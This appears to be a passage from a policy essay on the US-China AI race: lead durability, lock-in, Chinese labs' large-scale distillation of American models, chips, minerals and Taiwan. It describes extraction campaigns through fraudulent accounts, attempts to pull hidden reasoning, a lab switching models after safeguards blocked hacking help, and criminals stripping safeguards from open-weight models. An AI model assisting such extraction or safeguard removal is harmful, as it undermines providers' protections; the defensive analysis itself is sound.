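Graylin argues that any advantage in software is temporary. He notes that soon after Mythos Preview appeared, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.5, which did about as well on cyber tests. CAISI's results partly support him. GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent on a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 66 percent for Mythos Preview, but only 41 percent on building working exploits, compared with 57 percent for Mythos Preview. Both models are American, so these results are better evidence of how quickly a well-equipped competitor can catch up than of how quickly China can.

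Armed forces may also be too slow to use a short lead. According to Asia Society, the American military can take more than 12 months to approve a model for classified work, and it reportedly planned recent operations in Iran with a model that was 20 months old. With delays that long, a lab's six-month lead could be gone before a soldier used the model. Meeting Hegseth's 30-day target would help a lot.

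**Nuclear weapons.** Even after a very successful cyberattack, China could retaliate if some of its missiles survived. If an attacker had a 99 percent chance of disabling each of 100 missiles, and those chances were independent, at least one missile would survive 63 percent of the time. The main reason to take the danger seriously is that the chances might not be independent, since a single flaw in the command system could disable many missiles at once. But an attacker would have to be almost certain that the flaw existed, that China hadn't repaired it, and that China had no backup.

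The United States once had a far greater advantage in nuclear weapons than it now has in AI, and it was not decisive. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. During those years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. Asia Society uses the example to show how quickly rivals catch up. The example also shows that a government may be unwilling to do what is needed to make a temporary monopoly permanent.

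The comparison with the American nuclear monopoly is imperfect. The United States had few bombs at first, a more ruthless government might have used the monopoly differently, and AI, unlike a bomb, might help design better versions of itself. Still, America's lead in AI is about a tenth as long as its nuclear monopoly was, and China already has nuclear weapons.

A lead of a few months is unlikely to be decisive at the rates of progress seen in 2026. It could become decisive if AI learned to do most AI research by itself, which nobody can rule out for the next few years. Unless that happens, the lead is mostly valuable because it gives people time to do things like repair software before attackers get an equally good model.

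### How much worse a Chinese lead would be

Dictatorships often end because people stop obeying. Soldiers refuse to shoot, officials change sides, or a ruler dies and his deputies fight over who comes next. Anthropic fears that AI could replace human enforcers, which would remove this weakness. AI could also watch officials and soldiers, and detect a plot before the plotters trusted each other enough to act. A party that controlled such systems might stay in power for as long as they worked. If this lock-in argument is right, losing to China would be far worse than an ordinary defeat, because later generations couldn't undo it.

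The argument is plausible as a prediction about China, but an American lead would not prevent lock-in there, because older models are good enough for surveillance. The lead would matter more for people in other countries, whom China could otherwise threaten with better weapons. Global lock-in would require a decisive advantage, which a lead of a few months probably wouldn't give either country.

Critics also ask whether China would try to use a lead in AI to govern the rest of the world. The Party's record at home is a good reason to fear how it would treat people under its control, but it is weaker evidence that the Party wants to control other countries. Asia Society describes Chinese AI companies as competing fiercely for customers, mostly with each other. Graylin concedes that the state can still direct them when it thinks vital national interests are at stake. Governments also tend to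 become more ambitious as they gain power, so a large lead might change what China's leaders want, and their present plans can't settle what they would do with it.

Chinese labs' release of open-weight models poses a more immediate danger. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did and, in ten test tasks, never refused to help develop cyberattacks. If a Chinese lab took the lead and kept releasing open-weight models, criminals and terrorists could remove the remaining safeguards from the most capable AI in the world and use it.

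That danger is different from domination by the Party, and it's hard for both to exist at once. A model that anyone can download gives its country no monopoly, because American companies and soldiers can run it too. To use a lead against other countries, China's government would first have to stop its labs from releasing their best models. The labs might stop on their own once they were ahead. They release weights partly for business reasons, such as attracting researchers and customers, and Alibaba is already debating whether to continue.

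The comparison also depends on how America would use its lead. Americans can vote their government out, sue it and criticize it in the press, and Chinese citizens can't, which is a strong reason to prefer an American lead. But the lock-in argument applies to any government. Democracies depend on people who refuse illegal orders, so AI that replaced those people would remove a check on an American president, just as it would free a dictator from depending on people to obey him.

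People in other countries have less reason to trust either side, because they can't vote in American elections. Nobody knows who would control the lead when it mattered most. Anthropic expects transformative AI to arrive in 2028, the same year the United States will elect a new president. The unelected heads of a few companies might have as much say as the president.

Someone can think a Chinese lead would be much worse than an American one and still doubt that this justifies hurrying. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a lead of a few months lets its holder dominate the world, and that hurrying raises the chance that America is ahead by 10 percentage points. Hurrying then reduces the chance of Chinese domination by half a percentage point. If losing control of AI would be equally bad, hurrying is worth it on these grounds only if it adds less than half a point to that risk. Someone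 who thinks the chance of a decisive lead is 50 percent would accept up to five points of added risk.

These numbers are invented, and they include no harm from American domination. If American domination were half as bad as Chinese domination, hurrying would be worth only half as much added risk.

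## How much China's progress owes to American models

By the end of 2026, there was strong evidence that many Chinese labs had trained their models on American models' answers on a huge scale. There was much less evidence of how much this had sped up their progress, and therefore of how much an American slowdown would slow it.

### Where copied answers enter training

After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, the lab trains it on worked examples, such as math problems with full solutions, so that it learns to write similar solutions. The lab then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve problems by itself. A program checks the results, for example by running the model's code, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely.

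Copied answers mostly serve as the worked examples, though labs can also add them to the later part of pretraining. They give the model a first grasp of a task. In a classic 2015 paper on distillation, three Google researchers had the student learn how probable the teacher considered each possible answer. Companies don't reveal this to customers, so a competitor can copy only the text, as Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

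The first grasp matters because reinforcement learning can't start from nothing. In GRPO, DeepSeek's version of the technique, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Each answer then gets a score, called its advantage:

advantage = (reward for this answer − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then pushes the model toward the correct answers. If all eight attempts fail, they all score the same, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

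A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 6 percent chance of at least one success in 64 tries. If worked examples raise its success rate to 5 percent, that chance rises to 96 percent. A lab could reach the same 96 percent without examples by letting the model try about 3,300 times, so the examples mainly save computing power, which Chinese labs are short of. A former Alibaba engineer similarly told Reuters, according to AsiaOne, that after an American model answers a difficult question once, the Chinese team can keep the answer and train on it repeatedly.

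The most useful examples include the teacher's reasoning, the long working that a model writes before its final answer. American companies hide this working or show customers only a summary. In an Anthropic experiment reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a student that learned from the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. A student that learned from summaries scored 71.8 percent, so the full reasoning removed about 30 percent of the failures. OpenAI also found that exact reasoning gave an advantage, even after a little reinforcement learning, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026). However, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that after further reinforcement learning, less complete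 data can help a student as much as the full reasoning does.

The companies' experiments compare one kind of output from American models with another. A student model trained without any such output might have scored far below 71.8 percent or only slightly below it.

### What American companies and agencies have counted

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Chinese labs clearly value new American models, which an American slowdown would deny them.

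OpenAI made a similar complaint that month in a memo to a House committee, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, does not compete with Chinese companies. In Senate testimony in April, Toner (2026) also found "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models.

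The next day, Michael Kratsios published the White House memorandum that accused foreign entities of industrial-scale distillation. He conceded that the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). But ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* noted that they could seem comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. If Kratsios was right, benchmark scores exaggerate both China's progress and the benefits of copying.

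Anthropic's later counts were much larger. In June the company accused operators with links to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, according to Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) then described campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them. These add up to about 190 million exchanges, and Alibaba accounts for four fifths of that. (The June figure may overlap with the September one.)

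| Company | Exchanges in the February report | Exchanges in the September report | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | none | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | none | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
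| Xiaomi | none | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | no total | | |

The totals cover different periods, so they are hard to compare. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many requests a day. Some of the increase since February may come from better detection.

All of these campaigns targeted models that Anthropic sells to the public. The company saw no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. That supports the suggestion in *America First* that American labs could give China less to copy by releasing new capabilities later.

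On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory about six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. They called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. They also criticized the well-known figure of $5.6 million that DeepSeek reportedly spent on training a model. They said it leaves out the cost of the data that DeepSeek took from American models. It also leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged when it published the figure. The agencies wrote that the distillation campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the accusations a deliberate attack on China's AI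 development.

Other Chinese responses defend distillation. Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run *Global Times* in June that the whole industry uses it and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Labs do routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, a use Kratsios himself has praised. But Anthropic's complaint is about secret copying by competitors. Anthropic added SenseTime to its list three months after Tian's interview.

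Some official claims about particular models look less well supported. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). But in its September report, Anthropic describes the campaigns it had attributed to Chinese labs as aimed at Opus, a different line of models. A lab that is blocked from copying one model can often copy another. According to the same report, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and switched to an older Opus model and one from another American company.

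Companies and agencies have established that the copying happens, but they have a motive to exaggerate its importance. Anthropic wants strict export controls on chips, and rapid Chinese progress looks like a sign that they don't work. In February Anthropic answered that this progress depended "in significant part" on capabilities from American models, but it did not estimate how large that part was.

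### What Chinese documents show

Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese documents is useful because it doesn't rely on the accusers. The earliest example AsiaOne describes dates from November 2024, about two months after OpenAI released o1. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 of o1's answers and translated them with another OpenAI model. This gave them 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

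The data amounted to less than a thousandth of MiniMax's total in Anthropic's February count. The researchers published what they did and warned that too much distillation could discourage original research and leave developers waiting for somebody else's breakthroughs.

By 2026, training models on the output of other models had become an ordinary part of Chinese industry. Companies sold software that automated it and employed specialists to prepare the training data. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training examples in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents, and trained a small model to organize such teams.

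OpenAI had released GPT-4o almost two years before that last paper. An old American model is good enough for this kind of work, so an American slowdown would hardly affect it. Most of the published examples also concern small, cheap models. In its documents, Beijing encourages distillation as a way to spread AI through manufacturing, but it doesn't tell companies to copy American models. Reuters' review therefore shows how widely Chinese developers use answers from American models, but it is weaker evidence about how Moonshot or DeepSeek gets close to the frontier.

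A US official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people who knew how Chinese developers work, also interviewed by Reuters, called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

### Why the counts don't measure the effect

In his essay responding to Anthropic's February report, Lambert guessed that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. The set of worked examples for Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on, had about 20 billion, and he thought a set ten times as large would be reasonable. By that measure, the two companies had taken enough to improve their models noticeably. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much,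 although DeepSeek later collected far more.

On the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. But the benefit doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of data. A student model trained on a hundred good solutions to one kind of problem gains little from the next hundred. Anthropic found in its own research that distillation could greatly improve a model's coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these labs had taken.

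Many of the exchanges were not worked examples. Zhipu used most of its requests to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot sent some of its own customers' questions to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic didn't report what share. The counts also leave out answers from OpenAI's and Google's models, and the records SenseTime bought of other people's conversations with Claude. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures quantify how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

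Training on good answers from a strong model can even make a student model worse. Interconnects mentions many such cases. Lambert regards fitting another model's output into a lab's own training as a research problem, and thinks Chinese labs have probably made a lot of progress on it. In February, he concluded that distillation helped these labs overall but was not crucial to what their models could do.

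If copying were the main reason for China's progress, a large increase in copying should have brought Chinese models much closer to American ones. The total amount of copying Anthropic reported rose more than tenfold between February and September, but the measured gap between Chinese and American models shrank by a few months at most, from an average of seven months before 2026 to between four and eight. This is only weak evidence against heavy dependence, because American labs were also speeding up, and the gap might have grown without the extra copying.

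### Whether Chinese labs could manage without it

The best argument against heavy dependence on American models is that much of the recent improvement in reasoning comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. A lab can't substitute another model's answers, because they don't show which of its own model's behaviors lead to success. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing power, and the lab must also build reliable software to run and check them. Lambert concluded from Chinese labs' published research that they do this very well despite their shortage of chips.

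In January 2025, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a reasoning model it trained without worked examples by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model. The model's score on a difficult high-school math competition rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand worked examples, and R1 scored about 80 percent. In this case the examples made the reasoning easier to read and the model somewhat better, but most of the improvement didn't depend on them.

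R1-Zero still had some American influence, because its pretraining text came largely from the internet, which by then contained many answers from ChatGPT. Math is also unusually easy to check automatically. Good examples probably help more with tasks that are harder for a program to judge, such as writing a legal memo or doing a week of office work.

Chinese labs prefer to copy models because it is cheaper and faster, but they could also get examples from people. American labs pay data companies such as Scale AI, Surge and Mercor to hire scientists, lawyers and programmers, who solve problems and write down their reasoning. China has plenty of people who could do the same.

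Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in the spring of 2026 and found that China had no real equivalent of these data companies. One team had tried some Chinese vendors and found their work poor. Xu thinks this explains why Anthropic's February report was about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. All three are independent companies with little data of their own, whereas Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses. He predicted that an end to distillation would set the independent labs back temporarily and matter less to the large companies. He argued that Chinese firms would soon start selling data if labs would pay for it, since that is much easier than learning to make the most advanced chipmaking machines.

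Events have partly contradicted Xu. Alibaba, one of the large companies that supposedly had less need to copy, took more from Claude than every other lab on Anthropic's list combined. Xu had not ruled out that large companies also copied, and Alibaba may have copied heavily without needing to. Still, its campaign suggests that saving computing power is at least as important a reason to copy as a lack of data, and every Chinese lab wants to save computing power.

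The argument from reinforcement learning is also incomplete, because American models contribute to this kind of training even when none of their answers serve as examples. A lab that trains this way needs a wide variety of tasks, a reliable way to judge answers, and a way to stop its model from earning rewards by cheating. Meeting these needs is often harder than finding the first examples. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers to guide reinforcement learning. Alibaba used Claude to help build the simulated environments in which its models practice, and Zhipu used it to write tasks and tests.

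American models would continue to help Chinese labs during an American slowdown. The labs could still use today's models for grading and programming, and would miss out only on the better models that American labs had not yet built. Losing access to American models would set them back more.

Ending distillation might come too late to undo some of its benefits. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese labs make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distill, just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. MiniMax says that its M2.7 model helped with its own training. If a lab uses copied skills to build a good research assistant, it keeps the assistant after the copying stops, so its research stays permanently faster.

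Copying from American models probably saves Chinese labs months of work and a lot of computing power on particular skills, especially coding and long tasks for agents. The published evidence doesn't support the claim that copying is the core of how they build models. R1-Zero and the labs' own research on reinforcement learning suggest that they would keep improving without it, though more slowly, and nobody has measured by how much.

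### Chinese methods in American models

American developers also learn from China, and they rarely need to do it secretly because Chinese labs usually publish long technical reports along with their open-weight models. In 2025, Nvidia built Llama-Nemotron Ultra by training it first on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1, then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek had published. DeepSeek's license allows this kind of distillation. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle also used a version of GRPO and the output of Chinese models to train Olmo 3.

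It is harder to tell how much OpenAI, Anthropic and Google take from Chinese research, because they publish little about their methods. They can read it, and efficient methods may be worth more to them than to the Chinese labs that invented those methods. If a new technique cuts the computing power needed for training by a third, the lab with the most chips saves the most. But American labs reach most new capabilities first, so they have fewer examples to copy from Chinese labs than Chinese labs have from them.

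The exchange also depends on Chinese labs' willingness to publish, and a crackdown on distillation would give them a reason to become more secretive.

### How to measure the dependence

Anthropic's new safeguards created something close to an experiment. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on October 12, cites early evidence that distillers were harvesting around 90 to 99 percent less data from Claude. According to 许, the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. OpenAI followed in November. O’Shei reported that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

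If Chinese labs depend heavily on answers from American models, their progress should now slow down, but this would be hard to see. In the simple model of a leader and a follower, China gains 14 points a year on a capability index while it can copy. Without any leakage, it would gain 10 points a year if it did strong research of its own and 6 if it relied heavily on copying. After six months, it would have gained 5 or 3 points respectively, compared with 7 if nothing had changed. The two-point difference between these cases is less than two months of progress at the usual pace, and a lab can easily release a model two months early or late.

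The real effect would be smaller and slower than in the model. Distillation is only part of leakage, and Chinese labs still have the answers they collected earlier. They also need months to turn data into a finished model, and they may switch to American models with weaker protection. Washington announced tighter chip restrictions in November, so if Chinese progress slows in 2027, officials could credit either policy.

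Comparing Chinese labs would help separate the effect of losing American models' answers from the effect of chip restrictions. Neither Anthropic nor the three agencies accused ByteDance or Tencent of distilling American models, but both companies face the same chip restrictions as everyone else in China. If Moonshot and MiniMax fell behind them after the safeguards took effect, the loss of American models' answers would be a likely cause. The comparison would understate the effect of that loss if ByteDance had been copying undetected or had learned indirectly from the open-weight models of companies that did copy.

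Researchers could get a cleaner answer by training two models themselves, starting from the same pretrained model and using the same reinforcement learning. One would also get answers from American models as worked examples, while the other would get examples from people or from its own successful attempts. The researchers would then continue training the second model until it matched the first, and record the extra time and computing power this took. If a Chinese lab needs six months to produce a new generation with American answers and would need eight without them, copying accounts for a quarter of its speed.

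Anthropic has already done half of this experiment, and could add a student model trained without any of Claude's output. It would need to test several skills separately, because the results may be very different for math, where a program can check every answer, than for long projects. It would also need to run the experiment with and without Claude as a grader, since a lab that stopped copying an American model's answers might still use one to grade its own model's answers.

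## Chips, minerals and downloadable models: who depends on whom

Even without copying American models, a Chinese lab would need chips, and the best ones are American designs. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a share that includes the chips China makes itself. But the United States also buys Chinese minerals and uses Chinese models, and both countries need Taiwan's chip factories.

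### Where the computing power is

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the processing power of a single H100, a chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google has about five million units, roughly a quarter of the world's total. That implies about 20 million units worldwide, of which China has about two million.

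Smugglers probably brought in about a third of China's total. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 units through 2025, but the number could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. Some of the evidence comes from customs records. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

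Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times as much compute gives a lead of one to two years. America has about seven times as much compute as China, yet its models were only four to eight months ahead in 2026. Leakage probably explains part of the difference. American labs also use many of their chips to serve customers, and they have far more business than Chinese labs do. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

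### What Huawei can make

If no more foreign chips reached China, its labs would depend mostly on Huawei. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, McGuire projected that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The projection is widely quoted, and Anthropic used it in its paper on 2028. These figures generously assume that Huawei could make twice as many chips as in McGuire's central case. The percentage falls because Nvidia's chips improve much faster than Huawei's.

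| Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, generous assumptions | 4% | 2% | |
| McGuire, central case | under 3% | 1% | |
| Epoch AI, memory from all sources | under 4% | | |
| Epoch AI, advanced memory from China only | about 0.5% | | about 1% |

In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, with a combined computing power of 880,000 units, and that Nvidia would make 5.9 million, with a combined 23 million units. Nvidia's chips from that one year would have more computing power than the world had at the end of 2025.

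Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Chinese factories can supply to Huawei. Nvidia also gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its memory supports nearly 200 times as much computing power. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have only 11 times as much memory in 2028 but to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the gap in computing power would still be about 100 to one.

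Huawei does better than this in 2026 because it also uses weaker memory and foreign parts. About a third of its chips that year depend on foreign memory, most of which Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls on memory took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Many of the processors were also made abroad. According to McGuire, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC illicitly made nearly three million for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. The controls will therefore have their full effect only once these supplies are gone.

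China also lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese versions until after 2030, and it expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until then.

Huawei is a stronger competitor in running finished models than in training new ones. It can partly make up for weak chips by connecting thousands of them, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* describes real competition emerging in the market for running models. But when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

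### Renting chips abroad

For years, Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in other countries. *The Business Times*, citing *The New York Times*, reported that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Malaysia.

The US government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the aim was to stop these companies from getting around limits on chip shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center now needs a license if they know the center will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The rule also requires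 licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, which the government calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 can do about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000. The limit is therefore roughly 750 H100s, or about 220 of Nvidia's newer B300s. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the rule lets Chinese companies rent enough to serve some customers but far too few to compete at the frontier.

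Moonshot expected that losing all foreign computing power would double the time between its major releases, and the rule stops a little short of that. Zhipu is already behind schedule. People familiar with its plans told Reuters that it had meant to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. American safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model, and one person said the new rule could push it into 2027. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and said that a new design let it match much larger models.

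These are expectations from unnamed people, and it's too early to measure the rule's effects. Data centers that already served Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. But some Asian data centers were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and the price of renting a B300 fell by 7 percent between the end of October and late November. If the rule contributed to the drop, it is making compute cheaper for American labs as well as scarcer for Chinese ones.

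### Rare earths, gallium and germanium

Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China has about 90 percent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors. Rare earths are 17 metals, most of which aren't very rare. China has only about half of the known deposits, but it does most of the world's refining. Refining is dirty work with low profits, so other countries were willing to give it up. China also produces nearly all of the world's gallium and more than half of its refined germanium.

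AI processors are mostly silicon, so the industry needs these minerals mainly for the equipment around the processors. Manufacturers use gallium in power supplies and in the lasers that carry data between computers, germanium in optical fiber, and rare-earth magnets in hard drives, cooling fans and chipmaking machines. The amounts are small, and Ruberry reports that just over 5 percent of American chipmakers' equipment and materials come from China. But a factory that lacks one cheap material may be unable to finish its product, so a supplier with a small share of the spending can still have a lot of power.

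Beijing has mostly used this power in response to American restrictions. In December 2024, a day after Washington restricted sales of advanced memory, China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States. In April 2025, after Trump announced large tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. The following month Ford shut a Chicago car plant for a week because it couldn't get enough magnets. In October China announced much broader rules. They would have covered many foreign products containing tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths and required individual approval for uses in advanced chips.

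Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later. China agreed to suspend the October rules for a year, and in November it also suspended the ban on gallium and germanium for about a year. It kept the license requirement from April, which lets Beijing slow shipments without announcing it.

### Chinese models in American products

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customize. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar Chinese models from federal contract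 work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

American companies' reliance on downloadable Chinese models is a weaker form of dependence than the need for chips or magnets. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using it even if the developer never releases another. If Beijing stopped future releases, American companies would have time to switch while the old models went out of date. By contrast, a Chinese company that relies on Claude loses access as soon as Anthropic closes its account.

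Anthropic, which competes with Chinese downloadable models, says that businesses adopt them less than closed frontier models and that Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models closed. If that continues, American companies will either pay Chinese labs for access, which Beijing could cut off, or return to American suppliers. The more serious risk today is that a downloaded model contains hidden flaws, which are hard to find among its billions of parameters. That risk is a good reason to keep Chinese models out of power grids, but it gives Beijing little bargaining power.

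### Taiwan's factories

TSMC makes the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes a decades-long partnership between American chip designers and a Taiwanese industry of more than 300 companies. TSMC has opened a factory in Arizona, but it can't yet replace the ones in Taiwan.

A disruption would also hurt China badly. Epoch AI traced chips through each country's economy and found China 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. But that estimate covers whole economies, and AI is different because the United States has stopped TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. If a war destroyed TSMC's factories, American labs would lose nearly all of their new chips, while Huawei could keep making its own. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues on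 similar grounds that a war would disrupt China's chip production less than Taiwan's.

How much a war would threaten the American lead depends on when it happened. The United States had about 14 million units of computing power at the end of 2025. If Huawei made a million units a year, it would take more than a decade to match even that total. But in Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for China's memory industry, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million units in 2030 alone. America would therefore stay far ahead for years after a war in 2027, but could lose its lead quite quickly after one in 2031. *High stakes in the U.S.-China AI chip race* gives a related warning that America will be much more vulnerable if China ends its dependence on Taiwan first.

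*The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, recommends that Washington use this dependence to persuade Beijing that stability serves both countries. Export controls make that harder because they leave China's AI industry with less to lose if TSMC's factories stop production.

### Does mutual dependence restrain the two governments?

An optimistic view is that two countries that can hurt each other this much will be careful, and that each has something to bargain with. The trade conflict of 2025 partly supports this. In April, Washington blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier controls. It let sales resume in July, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said this was part of the deal on magnets. In the autumn, China suspended its October rules in exchange for the United States suspending a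 rule that extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies.

Mutual dependence didn't stop the United States and China from imposing most of these restrictions. They made deals only after each had shown that it could hurt the other. Washington then restricted rented chips in November 2026, the same month that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. This seriously hurt Chinese labs, and China's control over minerals didn't prevent it.

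Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a choice for Washington between making deals with China and strictly enforcing US controls, and predicts something in between. The record so far fits that prediction. Mutual dependence seems to do more to shorten the worst restrictions than to stop governments from trying them.

A shortage of magnets can stop a car factory within weeks, and voters notice, whereas a chip shortage caused by US export controls slows the next generation of models over months or years. Beijing can therefore get quick concessions in a crisis. An American president under pressure may be tempted to give up a long-term advantage in AI to get car factories in Michigan or Ohio running again.

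### Does coercion drive self-sufficiency?

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described "weaponized interdependence", in which a state that controls a central point in an economic network uses it to spy on other countries or cut them off. The targeted countries then have a strong reason to find another route, so the control point may lose its value.

High-bandwidth memory is a good example. Before the American controls of December 2024, Huawei could buy better memory from South Korea, so it had little reason to use Chinese products. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was devoting 5,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, and analysts expect 100,000 by the end of 2028. (Wafers are the silicon discs from which factories cut chips.)

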